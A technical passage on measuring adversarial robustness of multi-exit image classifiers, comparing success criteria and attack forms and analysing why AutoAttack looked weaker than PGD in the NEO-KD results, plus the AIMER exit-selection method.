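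Real models can show equally wide gaps between criteria. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, attacked four MNIST classifiers at once by running PGD on their mean loss. The classifiers' accuracies fell to 1.05%, 0.07%, 41.10% and 35.03%, averaging 19.3%, but at least one classifier was still right on 51.83% of the images. Depending on the criterion, a tester could report anything from under 0.1% to almost 52% for the same perturbed images. A second attack, which gave more weight to the classifiers hardest to fool, reduced the mean to 4.0% and the share of images that at least one classifier got right to 9.84%.

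The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would fool a classifier on all five MNIST images in a group, with each image analogous to an exit in a multi-exit network. Weighting the images equally fooled the classifier on 79.11% of images, but on all five images in only 38.05% of groups. Giving more weight to the hard images lowered the per-image rate to 72.28% and raised the whole-group rate to 53.70%.

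*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) avoids the ambiguity by reporting three success rates for attacks on several models: how often an image fools all of them, how often it fools each one, and the average of those individual rates. The paper treats the first as the most important because its attacks aim to fool every model at once.

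### Which criterion fits which inference rule

If the system always answers from exit k, an attack should count as successful when exit k is wrong, and R_k equals R_dep. In the anytime setting, any exit may have to answer, so a tester should report R_k for every exit, preferably with a separate attack on each. An attack should have to fool all exits when one perturbed image has to work on devices that stop at different exits.

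When confidence thresholds decide which exit answers, an attack's success should be judged only by the answer the system returns. A perturbation changes the exits' confidence as well as their predictions, so it can send an image to a different exit. In the example, the attack on image D succeeds even though only exit 2 misclassifies it, because exit 2 gives the answer. Two of the three exits misclassify image B, but the system stops at the first exit, which is correct, so the attack fails.

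If the system picks exit k at random with probability p_k, its expected accuracy is the sum of p_k · R_k over all exits. When the probabilities are equal, this is R_mean, the mean that many papers report. This expected accuracy assumes that the attacker has one try per image. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly will eventually reach a fooled exit, so R_any, taken over the exits that the system can pick, is the better measure in that case.

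When the system averages exits, the code should compute the mean logits and check whether the correct class still has the highest one. Other rules depend on how many exits agree. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes systems that stop once enough exits agree on a class. *SQUAD* (2026) takes a majority vote among a group of classifiers, then uses a statistical test to check that the classifiers that voted for the winning class are confident enough. If they aren't, the image goes on to the next group. No check on individual exits can reproduce these rules, so the tester has to run the complete system and compare its final answer with the label.

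Running the complete system shows whether an attack has succeeded under any deterministic rule, but it gives PGD no useful gradient because the result changes abruptly when an exit's confidence crosses a threshold. The tester therefore has to choose a smooth loss for the attack separately from the success criterion.

Accuracy is the wrong metric for attacks that aim at delay because, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, such attacks may leave the prediction unchanged. One example is DeepSloth, which *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes as lowering the confidence of the exits.

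### Single, average and max-average attacks

Hu and colleagues proposed the three loss targets that most later work on multi-exit networks has used. They call them attack forms, to distinguish them from algorithms such as PGD that carry out the search. If ℓᵢ(x′) is the cross-entropy loss at exit i, and every search stays within the budget ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the three forms are:

Single attack on exit i: xᵢ = the x′ that maximises ℓᵢ(x′)

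Average attack: x_avg = the x′ that maximises (1/L) · Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′)

Max-average attack: x_max = whichever of x₁, …, x_L has the highest (1/L) · Σⱼ ℓⱼ

The average attack searches once, following the gradient of the mean loss. The max-average attack runs a single attack on each exit and keeps the image with the highest mean loss, so it needs seven searches on a seven-exit network. Hu and colleagues wanted it to find an image that strongly fools one exit while also harming the rest.

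The average and max-average attacks both select images by their mean loss across exits, but the average attack can choose any image within the budget. With a perfect search, it would therefore reach a mean loss at least as high as the max-average attack's. PGD's search is imperfect, so the max-average attack sometimes finds an image with a higher mean loss. A higher mean loss doesn't guarantee more errors, because the increase may come from an exit that was already wrong.

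For their main tests, Hu and colleagues added exits to three ordinary networks and let each image leave at the first exit with low enough entropy. They measured the accuracy of the deployed answer. They tested the network with the most exits, a ResNet-38 with seven, on CIFAR-10 using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They tried nine attacks: a single attack on each exit, the average attack and the max-average attack. The table shows accuracy in per cent under five of these attacks for three versions of the network, each adversarially trained with a different form of attack.

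| Attack in the test | Training on last exit | Training on average attack | Training on max-average attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 12.02 | 71.56 | 69.71 |
| Exit 2 | 5.58 | 66.67 | 63.11 |
| Last exit | 42.74 | 47.52 | 49.82 |
| Average | 9.14 | 42.09 | 43.32 |
| Max-average | 7.15 | 40.53 | 43.43 |
| Lowest of all nine | 5.58 | 40.53 | 43.32 |

A badly chosen attack target can hide a model's weakness, as it did with the first version. That version kept 42.74% accuracy when attacked at its last exit, about as much as an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-38 (42.29%), but only 5.58% when attacked at exit 2. Training had protected the last exit, while the system could still answer from earlier exits that were much less protected.

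Hu and colleagues call the lowest of the nine scores the worst case. By this measure, the network trained on max-average attacks was about one point more robust than the ordinary ResNet-38. It also used 27% less computation. The one-point lead is uncertain because each of the nine scores covers the whole test set, and combining the attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, could lower the multi-exit network's 43.32% but not raise it. However, the ordinary network faced only one attack, so its score might also fall under a more thorough test.

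Neither the average nor the max-average attack was consistently stronger. On the ResNet-38 trained on average attacks, the max-average attack lowered accuracy by 1.6 points more than the average attack did. On the version trained on max-average attacks, the two attacks were almost equal. On a MobileNetV2 with three exits, the average attack was stronger against all three adversarially trained versions, by up to 3.4 points.

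### How much the choice of attack form matters

*NEO-KD* adopted the average and max-average attacks, but its main tables report R_mean and the accuracy of each exit rather than the accuracy of the deployed answer. The paper introduces a training method in which each exit learns from the predictions that neighbouring exits make on clean images. Its baseline is adversarial training without this addition. On CIFAR-10, a three-exit MSDNet gave these accuracies under PGD, in per cent:

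| Model | Attack form | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Max-average | 44.77 | 46.10 | 46.86 | 45.91 |
| Baseline | Average | 38.00 | 41.42 | 40.70 | 40.04 |
| NEO-KD | Max-average | 46.53 | 47.65 | 50.71 | 48.30 |
| NEO-KD | Average | 41.67 | 45.38 | 45.54 | 44.20 |

The baseline's mean accuracy is 45.91% under the max-average attack and 40.04% under the average attack, a difference of 5.9 points. Only the form of the attack differs between the two tests. The new training method, NEO-KD, improves on the baseline by less than that, 2.4 points under the max-average attack and 4.2 under the average attack. A reader who compared the baseline's accuracy under the max-average attack (45.91%) with NEO-KD's under the average attack (44.20%) could wrongly conclude that the baseline was more robust.

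The average attack was also stronger against the baseline on MNIST, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, probably because perturbations made for one exit often leave distant exits unharmed. In a separate test of the baseline on CIFAR-100, *NEO-KD* measured how often single attacks succeeded on images that all seven exits had classified correctly. Attacks on exit 7 fooled that exit 80.03% of the time, but fooled exit 2 only 15.01% of the time. The max-average attack always returns an image made for one exit, and R_mean counts every exit equally, so this metric favours the average attack. Hu and colleagues scored the deployed answer instead, so the exits that didn't answer had no effect on the score. This may be why the max-average attack compared better in their tests.

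The best form of attack can also depend on the algorithm. Xu and colleagues tested a five-exit MSDNet with confidence thresholds on CIFAR-10. With 20-step PGD, a single attack on the last exit left 42.31% accuracy, the average attack 43.65% and the max-average attack 48.96%. With AutoAttack, the figures were 35.21%, 35.10% and 34.22%, so the max-average attack was clearly the weakest under PGD but slightly the strongest under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues suggest that choosing a single attack by its mean loss across all exits doesn't always find the one that does the most damage to the system.

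They also point out that earlier evaluations attacked either one exit or all of them, and never a selection. Their "partial attack" allows any set E of exits, with |E| as the number of exits in it:

x_E = the x′ that maximises (1/|E|) · Σ over i in E of ℓᵢ(x′)

If E contains one exit, this is the single attack, and if E contains all exits, it is the average attack. A three-exit network has seven possible sets of exits, and a seven-exit network has 127. One of these is the set the deployed system uses, which makes a matched attack possible.

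## Reading the 2023 experiment in which the order reversed

In *NEO-KD*, PGD reduced the mean accuracy of a seven-exit network on CIFAR-100 to 18.05%. Mean accuracy was 36.49% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 37.98% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack, usually the strongest of the three, was the weakest here, almost 20 points behind PGD. The paper's explanation is that Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack were designed for networks with one exit. Its appendix and the code library it used point to a more specific cause, the image each attack returns when it fails.

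### The experiment and its results

The experiment uses an MSDNet to compare the baseline with NEO-KD, which trains each exit on the predictions that it and its neighbours make on clean images. It also gives each exit a different set of wrong classes to learn from, so that a perturbation made for one exit is less likely to fool the others.

All three attacks are average attacks. The table shows each exit's percentage accuracy on the attacked test images and the mean of the seven accuracies (R_mean).

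| Exit | PGD-100, baseline | PGD-100, NEO-KD | CW, baseline | CW, NEO-KD | AutoAttack, baseline | AutoAttack, NEO-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.82 | 20.38 | 35.31 | 31.56 | 31.32 | 31.56 |
| 2 | 17.24 | 21.29 | 35.72 | 34.55 | 34.24 | 34.55 |
| 3 | 19.03 | 23.22 | 36.47 | 38.20 | 37.27 | 38.20 |
| 4 | 19.41 | 24.38 | 36.85 | 40.60 | 39.67 | 40.60 |
| 5 | 18.97 | 24.44 | 37.20 | 43.48 | 41.20 | 43.48 |
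| 6 | 17.90 | 23.82 | 37.19 | 44.03 | 41.73 | 44.03 |
| 7 | 16.96 | 22.21 | 36.68 | 43.01 | 40.45 | 43.01 |
| Mean | 18.05 | 22.82 | 36.49 | 39.35 | 37.98 | 39.35 |

PGD left the lowest accuracy at every exit of both models. On the baseline, the accuracy gap between PGD and AutoAttack grew from 14.5 points at exit 1 to 23.8 points at exit 6. Even the max-average form of PGD was stronger than AutoAttack, leaving the baseline with a mean accuracy of 27.12% in the paper's main tests.

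### The authors' explanation

*NEO-KD* notes that the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack are normally stronger than PGD on single-exit networks but become weaker "when taking all exits into account". According to the appendix, this is because both attacks were designed for single-exit networks, so the versions adapted to several exits are relatively weak.

PGD was designed for single-exit networks too. An explanation has to show what went wrong with the other two attacks that didn't go wrong with PGD, and the details of the adaptation help here. The authors changed what each attack pushes on as follows:

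- The Carlini-Wagner attack lowers the mean margin over all exits.
- APGD and targeted APGD raise the mean loss over all exits.
- FAB uses the mean of the exits' gradients.
- Square Attack keeps a random square if it raises the mean loss.

They also set the success criterion in each of these attacks to require that all seven exits be wrong, although the scores in the table include every exit fooled.

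A poor search is an unlikely cause of the gap. The adapted AutoAttack was fairly thorough. It used 50 steps for the gradient attacks and 5,000 queries for Square Attack, and it considered all pairs of classes in targeted APGD and FAB. It includes APGD on cross-entropy, which tries to increase the same mean loss as PGD, and by the code's own criterion the combination can't do worse than this component. For poor search to explain the gap, APGD would have to be about 20 points worse than PGD at raising the same loss. On the 43 single-output models that Croce and Hein tested, APGD was slightly better than PGD on average.

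### What the attack code returns after a failure

An attack function returns one image for every image it receives, including those it failed to turn into adversarial examples. *NEO-KD* took its remaining attack settings from Torchattacks, the code library whose simplified Carlini-Wagner attack came up earlier. The library's APGD code shows what happens to the failures. Torchattacks runs the attack in four stages:

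1. Make a copy of the clean images, which will serve as the output.
2. Check which images the model classifies correctly, and attack only those.
3. During the attack, store the most recent version of each image that fooled the model.
4. Overwrite the copy with the stored version, but only for images that fooled the model at some point.

If no perturbed version of an image fools the model, the attack returns the clean original. It discards every attempt, even if it made 50 and raised the loss considerably.

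The code has a second mode that returns the image with the highest loss, whether or not it fools the model. The standard way of calling the attack doesn't use this mode, so a tester has to know about it and switch it on.

PGD in Torchattacks has no success check, so it always returns its last attempt.

In the Torchattacks source, targeted APGD follows the same four stages once for each wrong class, skipping images that an earlier target has already broken. FAB returns a changed image only if it fools the model and lies within the budget, so it returns the original even if the changed image fools the model from just outside the budget. The Carlini-Wagner code also starts from a copy of the clean images, and replaces an image only when it finds a misclassified version closer to the original than any it has found before.

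| Attack | Which images it attacks | Returned after a success | Returned after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | All | Last attempt | Last attempt |
| APGD and targeted APGD | Those classified correctly | Most recent successful attempt | Clean original |
| FAB | Those classified correctly | Closest success within the budget | Clean original |
| Carlini-Wagner | All | Closest success | Clean original |

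On a single-output network, these differences don't affect robust accuracy. If an attack fails on an image, the model classifies both the final attempt and the clean original correctly, so the image counts as correct whichever one the attack returns. Returning the original also lets a tester see at once which images the attack failed on.

When an attack must fool all seven exits to succeed and returns the original image otherwise, it discards even an attempt that fools six exits, just as partial successes were lost in the earlier five-image example. The exits must also be wrong at the same step, so an attempt that fools exits 1 to 4 at step 20 and exits 5 to 7 at step 30 counts as a failure unless some single step fools all seven.

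Torchattacks has a general tool for combining attacks, called MultiAttack. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), the technical report that introduced the library, describes the tool as a way to generate more powerful adversarial examples. Its documentation page, *Wrappers*, doesn't specify which image MultiAttack returns when all the attacks fail. For combinations of the attacks checked here, excluding PGD, the choice would make no difference, because each attack returns the original image when it fails.

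### An example with 100 images

Suppose a network has three exits, and all of them classify 100 clean images correctly. PGD fools all three exits on 40 images, two exits on 30, one exit on 20 and none on 10. It returns its last attempt for each image.

AutoAttack, run with the all-exits criterion, fools all three exits on 50 images. It returns the other 50 unchanged, and every exit classifies them correctly.

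| | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Returned images that fool all three exits | 40 | 50 |
| Returned images that fool two exits | 30 | 0 |
| Returned images that fool one exit | 20 | 0 |
| Returned images that fool no exit | 10 | 50 |
| Correct predictions out of 300 | 100 | 150 |
| Mean exit accuracy (R_mean) | 33.3% | 50% |
| Images with at least one correct exit (R_all) | 60% | 50% |

The 100 correct predictions under PGD come from one exit on each of 30 images, two exits on each of 20, and three exits on each of 10. The 150 under AutoAttack all come from the 50 images on which the attack failed.

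AutoAttack is stronger than PGD by the criterion in AutoAttack's own code, breaking 50 images to PGD's 40, but it looks much weaker by mean exit accuracy. To match PGD's 33.3% under this return rule, AutoAttack would have to fool every exit on about 67 of the 100 images.

AutoAttack's attempts on the 50 failures might still have fooled some of the exits. Suppose its last attempts had fooled two exits on 25 of them, one exit on 15 and none on 10. If the code had returned those attempts, the exits would have made 85 correct predictions out of 300, a mean accuracy of 28.3%. AutoAttack would then have beaten PGD by both measures without any change to its search.

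A simplified case shows how many partial successes it would take to produce a gap as large as the real one. If PGD and AutoAttack fooled all seven exits of the baseline on exactly the same images, the 19.93-point gap between their means would come entirely from predictions that PGD turned wrong on the remaining images. That is about 1.4 exits per image, averaged over the whole test set.

The remaining images make up at least 41.73% of the test set, because exit 6 still classified that share correctly after AutoAttack. PGD would need to have fooled, on average, at most 3.3 of the seven exits on each of them. That seems plausible, because exits of this network often disagree about the same perturbed image. When *NEO-KD* used PGD to attack exit 4 of the baseline, on images that all seven exits had classified correctly, it fooled that exit on 73.32% of images and each of the other exits on only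 23% to 32%. Those were single attacks, though. An average attack spreads its effect more evenly across the exits, so it may less often fool only some of them. The paper doesn't report how many exits each perturbed image fooled.

For the same reason, the table can't show which attack was better at fooling every exit at once. Given PGD's exit accuracies, its R_all could be anywhere from 19.41% to 100%.

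### What the return rule predicts for each exit

The explanation also makes a prediction about the separate exits. Let C_k be the accuracy of exit k on clean images. Let a_k be the share of test images that exit k classified correctly before the attack and on which the attack then fooled every exit. The attack returns a changed image only if every exit misclassifies it. After the attack, exit k is therefore right on the images it had right before, except those that the attack broke:

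R_k = C_k − a_k

An exit that does better on clean images therefore tends to keep its advantage after the attack. Suppose exit 1 is right on 45% of clean images and exit 6 on 55%. If the attack makes both exits misclassify 14% of the test set, all of them images that both had classified correctly, the reported accuracies would be 31% and 41%, still ten points apart. PGD's figures have no such link to clean accuracy because every exit classifies a perturbed version of every image.

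The baseline's accuracies under AutoAttack fit this prediction, rising from 31.32% at exit 1 to 41.73% at exit 6 and then dipping to 40.45%. Under PGD, accuracy at the same exits ranges only from 16.82% to 19.41% and is about the same at the last exit as at the first. *NEO-KD* doesn't report clean accuracies for CIFAR-100, but on Tiny-ImageNet the baseline's clean accuracy rises from 43.10% to 50.70% across its five exits. The AutoAttack accuracies look much like clean accuracies minus a roughly constant amount.

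NEO-KD's lead over the baseline also shrinks, as expected, from 4.77 points under PGD to 1.37 under AutoAttack. If AutoAttack returned many clean originals, the lead under AutoAttack should move towards the lead on clean images, which is probably small. On Tiny-ImageNet, NEO-KD leads by 0.49 points on clean images and by 2.95 under PGD's average attack.

Neither pattern is conclusive. Accuracy can also rise across exits under PGD. On ImageNet, the baseline's accuracy under the PGD average attack was 18.20% at exit 1 and 28.73% at exit 4.

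The baseline's Carlini-Wagner column is harder to explain. The library's version of this attack also returns the original image when it fails, yet the column is almost flat, from 35.31% to 37.20%. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was four points higher than under AutoAttack at exit 1 and almost four points lower at exit 7. This is consistent with the formula if the Carlini-Wagner attack broke more of the images that only the later exits classified correctly. It may have had more chances to do so, because the library's Carlini-Wagner code skips no images, while the adapted AutoAttack may have skipped any image that even one exit misclassified. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't describe the adapted code.

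The explanation is an inference, although a fairly strong one. The paper states the all-exits criterion, and the library's source code shows the return rule, but the authors may not have kept that rule. Kim warns that a model must return a single vector of class scores for the library to work, so the authors had to modify the attacks before running them on seven exits, and they could have changed the return rule at the same time. Their modified code would show whether they did, and so would the saved attack images, because anyone could count how many were identical to the originals.

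### Errors and inconsistencies in the table

The most visible problem is that NEO-KD's results under the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack are identical to two decimal places at all seven exits. Two different attacks would almost never produce this by chance. It could happen if both attacks failed on every image and returned it unchanged, because both columns would then show clean accuracy. But the two attacks gave different results on the baseline, so at least one of them must have succeeded on some images there, and it would be odd for it to fail completely on a similar network.

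A copying error is more likely, and NEO-KD's Carlini-Wagner column is probably the wrong one. Its numbers rise steeply from exit 1 to exit 6, like the baseline's AutoAttack column and unlike the baseline's flat Carlini-Wagner column. If the column is wrong, the table contains no real Carlini-Wagner result for NEO-KD. The baseline beats NEO-KD only at exits 1 and 2 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the error may explain both results.

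There is also some doubt about which networks the authors tested. The appendix to *NEO-KD* states that both models in this comparison were trained on average attacks. The paper's main tests use models trained on max-average attacks, and the PGD results match those instead:

| NEO-KD model, PGD average attack | Exit 1 | Exit 4 | Exit 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with the reversal | 20.38 | 24.38 | 22.21 | 22.82 |
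| Trained on max-average attacks | 20.41 | 24.30 | 22.39 | 22.88 |
| Trained on average attacks | 14.64 | 16.07 | 15.59 | 15.63 |

The first two rows agree to within 0.2 points at every exit, including those not shown here. The PGD figures almost certainly come from the model trained on max-average attacks, despite what the appendix states.

The Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack results might still come from the model trained on average attacks. In that case the table would compare attacks on two different networks, but this wouldn't explain the reversal. PGD left the average-trained model with 15.63% accuracy, so comparing the attacks on that model alone would widen the gap between PGD and AutoAttack from 16.5 points to almost 24.

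The attack settings don't quite match either. The appendix gives a budget of 0.03 for all the attacks in the table, while the rest of the paper uses 8/255, or about 0.0314, on this dataset. It also gives 50 steps for all of them, although the table labels PGD as "PGD-100". A budget 4% smaller weakens an attack only slightly and can't plausibly account for a 20-point difference. The number of steps seems to have had little effect on PGD, since its results closely match those from the main tests at 50 steps.

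The norm used for the Carlini-Wagner attack is a more serious uncertainty. According to the appendix, every attack in the comparison uses the L-infinity norm, but the Carlini-Wagner attack in Torchattacks minimises L2 distance and has no budget. The reported results may come from PGD with the CW loss, from the L2 attack with its images clipped to the budget afterwards, or from the L2 attack without any limit. Clipping could undo many successes, since an attack that minimises L2 distance can make a few large changes.

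If there was no limit, the 36.49% would mean that the attack often failed to find an adversarial change of any size. The figure would then reflect the quality of the search more than the robustness of the network. Such failures do happen with this code. Torchattacks' introductory page, *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, includes a small benchmark on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack left two adversarially trained models with 14% and 22% accuracy, although a large enough change can fool any classifier of this kind. The code can also stop early, because it processes images in batches and ends the attack on every image in a batch if the batch's total loss has risen at one of its regular checks.

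The Carlini-Wagner results are weaker evidence for the reversal than the AutoAttack results, because readers can't tell what the Carlini-Wagner attack was allowed to change and one of its two columns is probably a copy.

The abstract page for *NEO-KD* in the NeurIPS 2023 proceedings has no correction notice. Until a corrected table or the attack code appears, the PGD columns are the most reliable basis for comparing the two training methods, because they agree with the paper's main results and give the lowest accuracy for both models. In those columns, NEO-KD improves accuracy over the baseline from 18.05% to 22.82%. The higher accuracies under the two supposedly stronger attacks are not further evidence of improvement, since an attack that returns clean images can make any network look more robust than it is.

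## Matching the attack to the exits the defender uses

The 2023 experiment counted an attack as successful only if it fooled seven exits at once, then scored each exit separately. It therefore can't show how AutoAttack compares with PGD when both target the exit that gives the network's answer. To make that comparison, Xu and colleagues built a network in 2025 that always answers from the same exit. They attacked its exits one at a time and scored only the answer. AutoAttack did worse than PGD whenever they targeted another exit, and slightly better when they targeted the answering exit.

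### A network that always answers from exit 3

The network is a ResNet-18 with four exits, tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table shows exit 3's accuracy (%) under attacks aimed at different exits.

| Exits attacked | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack minus PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 75.44 | 80.15 | +4.71 |
| Exit 2 | 65.41 | 74.28 | +8.87 |
| Exit 3 | 43.24 | 42.41 | −0.83 |
| Exit 4 | 54.12 | 59.34 | +5.22 |
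| All four (average attack) | 50.51 | 56.49 | +5.98 |

These gaps are far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.07 points.

The usual order of attack strength returns in the exit 3 row because the network works as an ordinary single-output classifier in that case. When the attack targets exit 3 and the system also answers from exit 3, the fourth block and the other exits affect neither the attack nor the score.

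Results for single-exit networks in the same paper make a simple fault in the AutoAttack code unlikely. Xu and colleagues tried four kinds of adversarial training on each of two such networks, and AutoAttack left lower accuracy than PGD-100 in all eight cases. For example, after adversarial training with PGD, the standard image classifier VGG-16 kept 46.13% accuracy under PGD-100 and 43.09% under AutoAttack.

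The return rule predicts the pattern in the table. Xu and colleagues based their attacks on Torchattacks, in which APGD and FAB return the clean original when they fail. If an attack fails to fool exit 1, PGD returns its last attempt, which may still fool exit 3, while AutoAttack returns the original, which exit 3 probably classifies correctly. The library's APGD code also skips any image that the attacked exit misclassifies before any perturbation. Early exits tend to be less accurate, so an attack on exit 1 may skip many images that exit 3 gets right. When the attack targets exit 3 and the defender also answers from exit 3, the rule makes no difference, because exit 3 classifies both the failed attempt and the clean original correctly.

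The PGD results give little support for another possible explanation, that AutoAttack's better search fits the perturbation too closely to the attacked exit and so affects the other exits less. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 didn't reduce the effect on exit 3. Accuracy there was almost unchanged when the attack targeted exit 1 (75.43% and 75.44%), and it fell from 65.76% to 65.41% for attacks on exit 2 and from 56.54% to 54.12% for attacks on exit 4.

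### Why attacks on other exits are weaker

A perturbation made for one exit affects the others only through the blocks they share, and this effect can be limited. In *NEO-KD*, attacks targeting a single exit of the seven-exit CIFAR-100 baseline fooled that exit on 73% to 82% of images, but the other exits on 23.68% on average.

Attacks also transfer better between nearby exits than between distant ones. Attacks fooled an exit next to the target on about 31% of images. An attack on exit 1 fooled exit 7 on 12.89%, and an attack on exit 7 fooled exit 1 on 16.38%. The ResNet-18 results are broadly similar, since attacks on exits 2 and 4 damaged exit 3 more than attacks on exit 1 did.

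*NEO-KD* reports that its training method reduces this transfer from 23.68% to 20.12%. However, the method also made the targeted exits harder to fool, lowering the average attack success rate on them from 77% to 61%. As a share of success on the targeted exit, success on other exits rose slightly, from about 31% to 33%. The lower transfer figure therefore seems to come from stronger individual exits rather than more independent ones.

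Xu and colleagues extend the idea from single exits to sets of exits. They use the term attack-defence mismatch for cases where the attacked set differs from the set that produces the answer. If the attack covers too few exits, the others can correct the average, and if it covers too many, it is partly directed at exits that aren't used for the answer. Attacking all four exits of the ResNet-18 with PGD-100 left 50.51% accuracy, while attacking exit 3 alone left 43.24%.

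Xu and colleagues assume that a matched attack is always the strongest. To check this on a four-exit ResNet-18, they used every run of consecutive exits both as the attack's target and as the source of the answer. The matched attack usually gave the lowest accuracy, and they attribute the rare exceptions on other networks to small samples. These results support the assumption but don't prove it. When the defender combines several exits, even a matched attack optimizes a slightly different quantity from the one that determines the answer, because the attack raises the mean of the exits' losses while the defender answers from the mean of their logits.

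### How AIMER chooses the exits to attack

If the defender always uses the same exit, a tester can find it in the code and attack it. A defender may instead choose exits at random or by confidence threshold, in which case no single set of exits matches every image. Xu and colleagues' AIMER (Adaptive Evaluation of Multi-Exit Robustness) is a procedure for choosing the best set to attack. It leaves the attack algorithm unchanged and treats the test as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever accuracy the defender loses. The attacker knows how often the defender uses each set of exits, but not which set will answer for a particular image.

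1. List every possible set of exits. A network with L exits has 2^L − 1 of them, so a four-exit network has 15.
2. Attack a small sample of images once for each set, and record how accurate every possible answering set is on the results. These accuracies form the payoff matrix M, with a row for each attacked set and a column for each answering set.
3. Write down the defender's strategy s, which gives the probability of each answering set.
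4. Calculate the expected accuracy for each row and choose the row with the lowest value. If several rows tie, choose among them at random.
5. Attack the whole test set using the chosen exits.

For an attacked set A and answering sets D, the quantity in step 4 is:

expected accuracy(A) = Σ over D of s(D) · M(A, D)

The third step depends on the inference rule. If the defender always uses the same exit, that exit has probability 1. If the defender chooses an exit at random, the probabilities are known. If the defender uses confidence thresholds, AIMER runs the average attack on a sample, counts how often the system stops at each exit, and uses those frequencies as probabilities.

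Consider a network with two exits and these invented accuracies, in per cent:

| Exits attacked | Exit 1 answers | Exit 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 40 | 62 |
| Exit 2 | 66 | 42 |
| Both | 47 | 49 |

If the defender uses each exit half the time, the expected accuracy is 51% when the attacker targets exit 1 alone, 54% for exit 2 alone and 48% for both, so the attacker should target both. If the defender uses exit 1 for 80% of images, these accuracies become 44.4%, 61.2% and 47.4%, so the attacker should target exit 1 alone.

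For the ResNet-18 that always takes its output from exit 3, AIMER with PGD-100 reduced accuracy to 43.21%, almost the same as a direct attack on exit 3. The headline figure in Xu and colleagues' abstract, a 13.52-point reduction under AutoAttack, also comes from this network. Accuracy was 55.92% under the max-average attack and 42.40% under AIMER, but any tester who knew the inference rule could have attacked exit 3 directly.

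The gains were smaller on the six networks with confidence thresholds. With AutoAttack, AIMER reduced accuracy by less than one point more than the strongest of the three older attack forms (a single attack on the last exit, the average attack and the max-average attack). With PGD-100, it reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 4.7 points more, and the largest gain was on an MSDNet.

Thresholds are the hardest case because AIMER treats the choice of exit as random, when it depends on the image. AIMER takes the exit frequencies from the average attack, but a different attack may send images to different exits. It also chooses one strategy for the whole test set, although an image that leaves at exit 1 may need a different target from one that leaves at exit 4. AIMER's result is therefore still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

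### What AIMER costs

Building the payoff matrix for the four-exit ResNet-18 took 102 seconds on one graphics card, with five batches of 128 images. Using more than two batches made little difference to the final accuracies. With five, the matrix's mean squared error was below 0.0001, or a typical error of at most about one percentage point. That is precise enough to separate targets whose results differ widely, but not those that differ by a fraction of a point.

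The number of sets roughly doubles with each added exit. If each set takes as long to test as it did on the ResNet-18, testing would take about 14 minutes for a seven-exit network and almost eight hours for a twelve-exit network. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method for networks with many exits.

After this preparation, AIMER runs a single search on a chosen set of exits, while the max-average attack runs one search per exit. Testing the ResNet-18 with six attack algorithms, five times each, took about 30 hours with the max-average attack and a little over eight with AIMER, including the time to compute the matrix.

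Xu and colleagues also compared AIMER with expectation over transformation (EoT), the standard technique for attacking random defences. At each step, EoT samples the defence's random choice several times and averages the gradients. On a ResNet-18 with thresholds, AIMER with 20 steps of PGD left 45.22% accuracy and took 3.9 milliseconds per image. EoT left 50.93% with one sampled exit per step, 47.37% with five and 45.12% with twenty, so it needed about twenty times as much computation per image to match AIMER.

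The comparison makes averaging look more expensive than it has to be. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), which studies defences that pick one of several classifiers at random, notes that the attacker can calculate the expected loss exactly when the number of classifiers is finite. The same applies to exits. If the system uses exit k with probability p_k, the expected loss is:

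expected loss = Σ over k of p_k · ℓ_k(x′)

One run through the network gives the losses at all the exits, so the attacker can weight each loss by its exit's probability and average them exactly, without sampling. If every exit is equally likely, this is the average attack. When thresholds choose the exit, the probabilities change with the image, and exact averaging has the same weakness as AIMER.

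### Networks on which the reversal remains

Xu and colleagues tested eight multi-exit models in this way. The table compares PGD-100 and AutoAttack on each, first with the average attack and then with the exits that AIMER chose. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and the other results are for CIFAR-10. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and RANet and L2W-DEN are networks designed for early exits.

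| Network | How it answers | Average, PGD-100 | Average, AutoAttack | AIMER, PGD-100 | AIMER, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Exit 3 | 50.51 | 56.49 | 43.21 | 42.40 |
| VGG-16 (SVHN) | Exit 3 or 5 at random | 40.86 | 43.42 | 37.70 | 40.70 |
| VGG-16 (SVHN) | Thresholds | 37.93 | 39.97 | 35.69 | 38.56 |
| MSDNet | Thresholds | 38.40 | 35.10 | 33.73 | 33.64 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Thresholds | 49.43 | 52.27 | 46.68 | 47.02 |
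| RANet | Thresholds | 43.50 | 53.66 | 42.38 | 43.39 |
| ViT-B/16 | Thresholds | 50.78 | 56.58 | 49.10 | 54.98 |
| L2W-DEN | Thresholds | 44.67 | 65.04 | 41.86 | 62.15 |

Under the average attack, the order reverses on seven of the eight models. The exception is MSDNet, the same type of network on which *NEO-KD* found a gap of almost 20 points. The architecture alone therefore doesn't cause the reversal. The two MSDNets differed in training, dataset and number of exits, and *NEO-KD* scored every exit, while Xu and colleagues scored the network's answer.

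Choosing better exits to attack often helps AutoAttack more than PGD. The gap between them shrinks from 10.2 points under the average attack to 1.0 under AIMER on RANet, and from 2.8 to 0.3 on the WideResNet.

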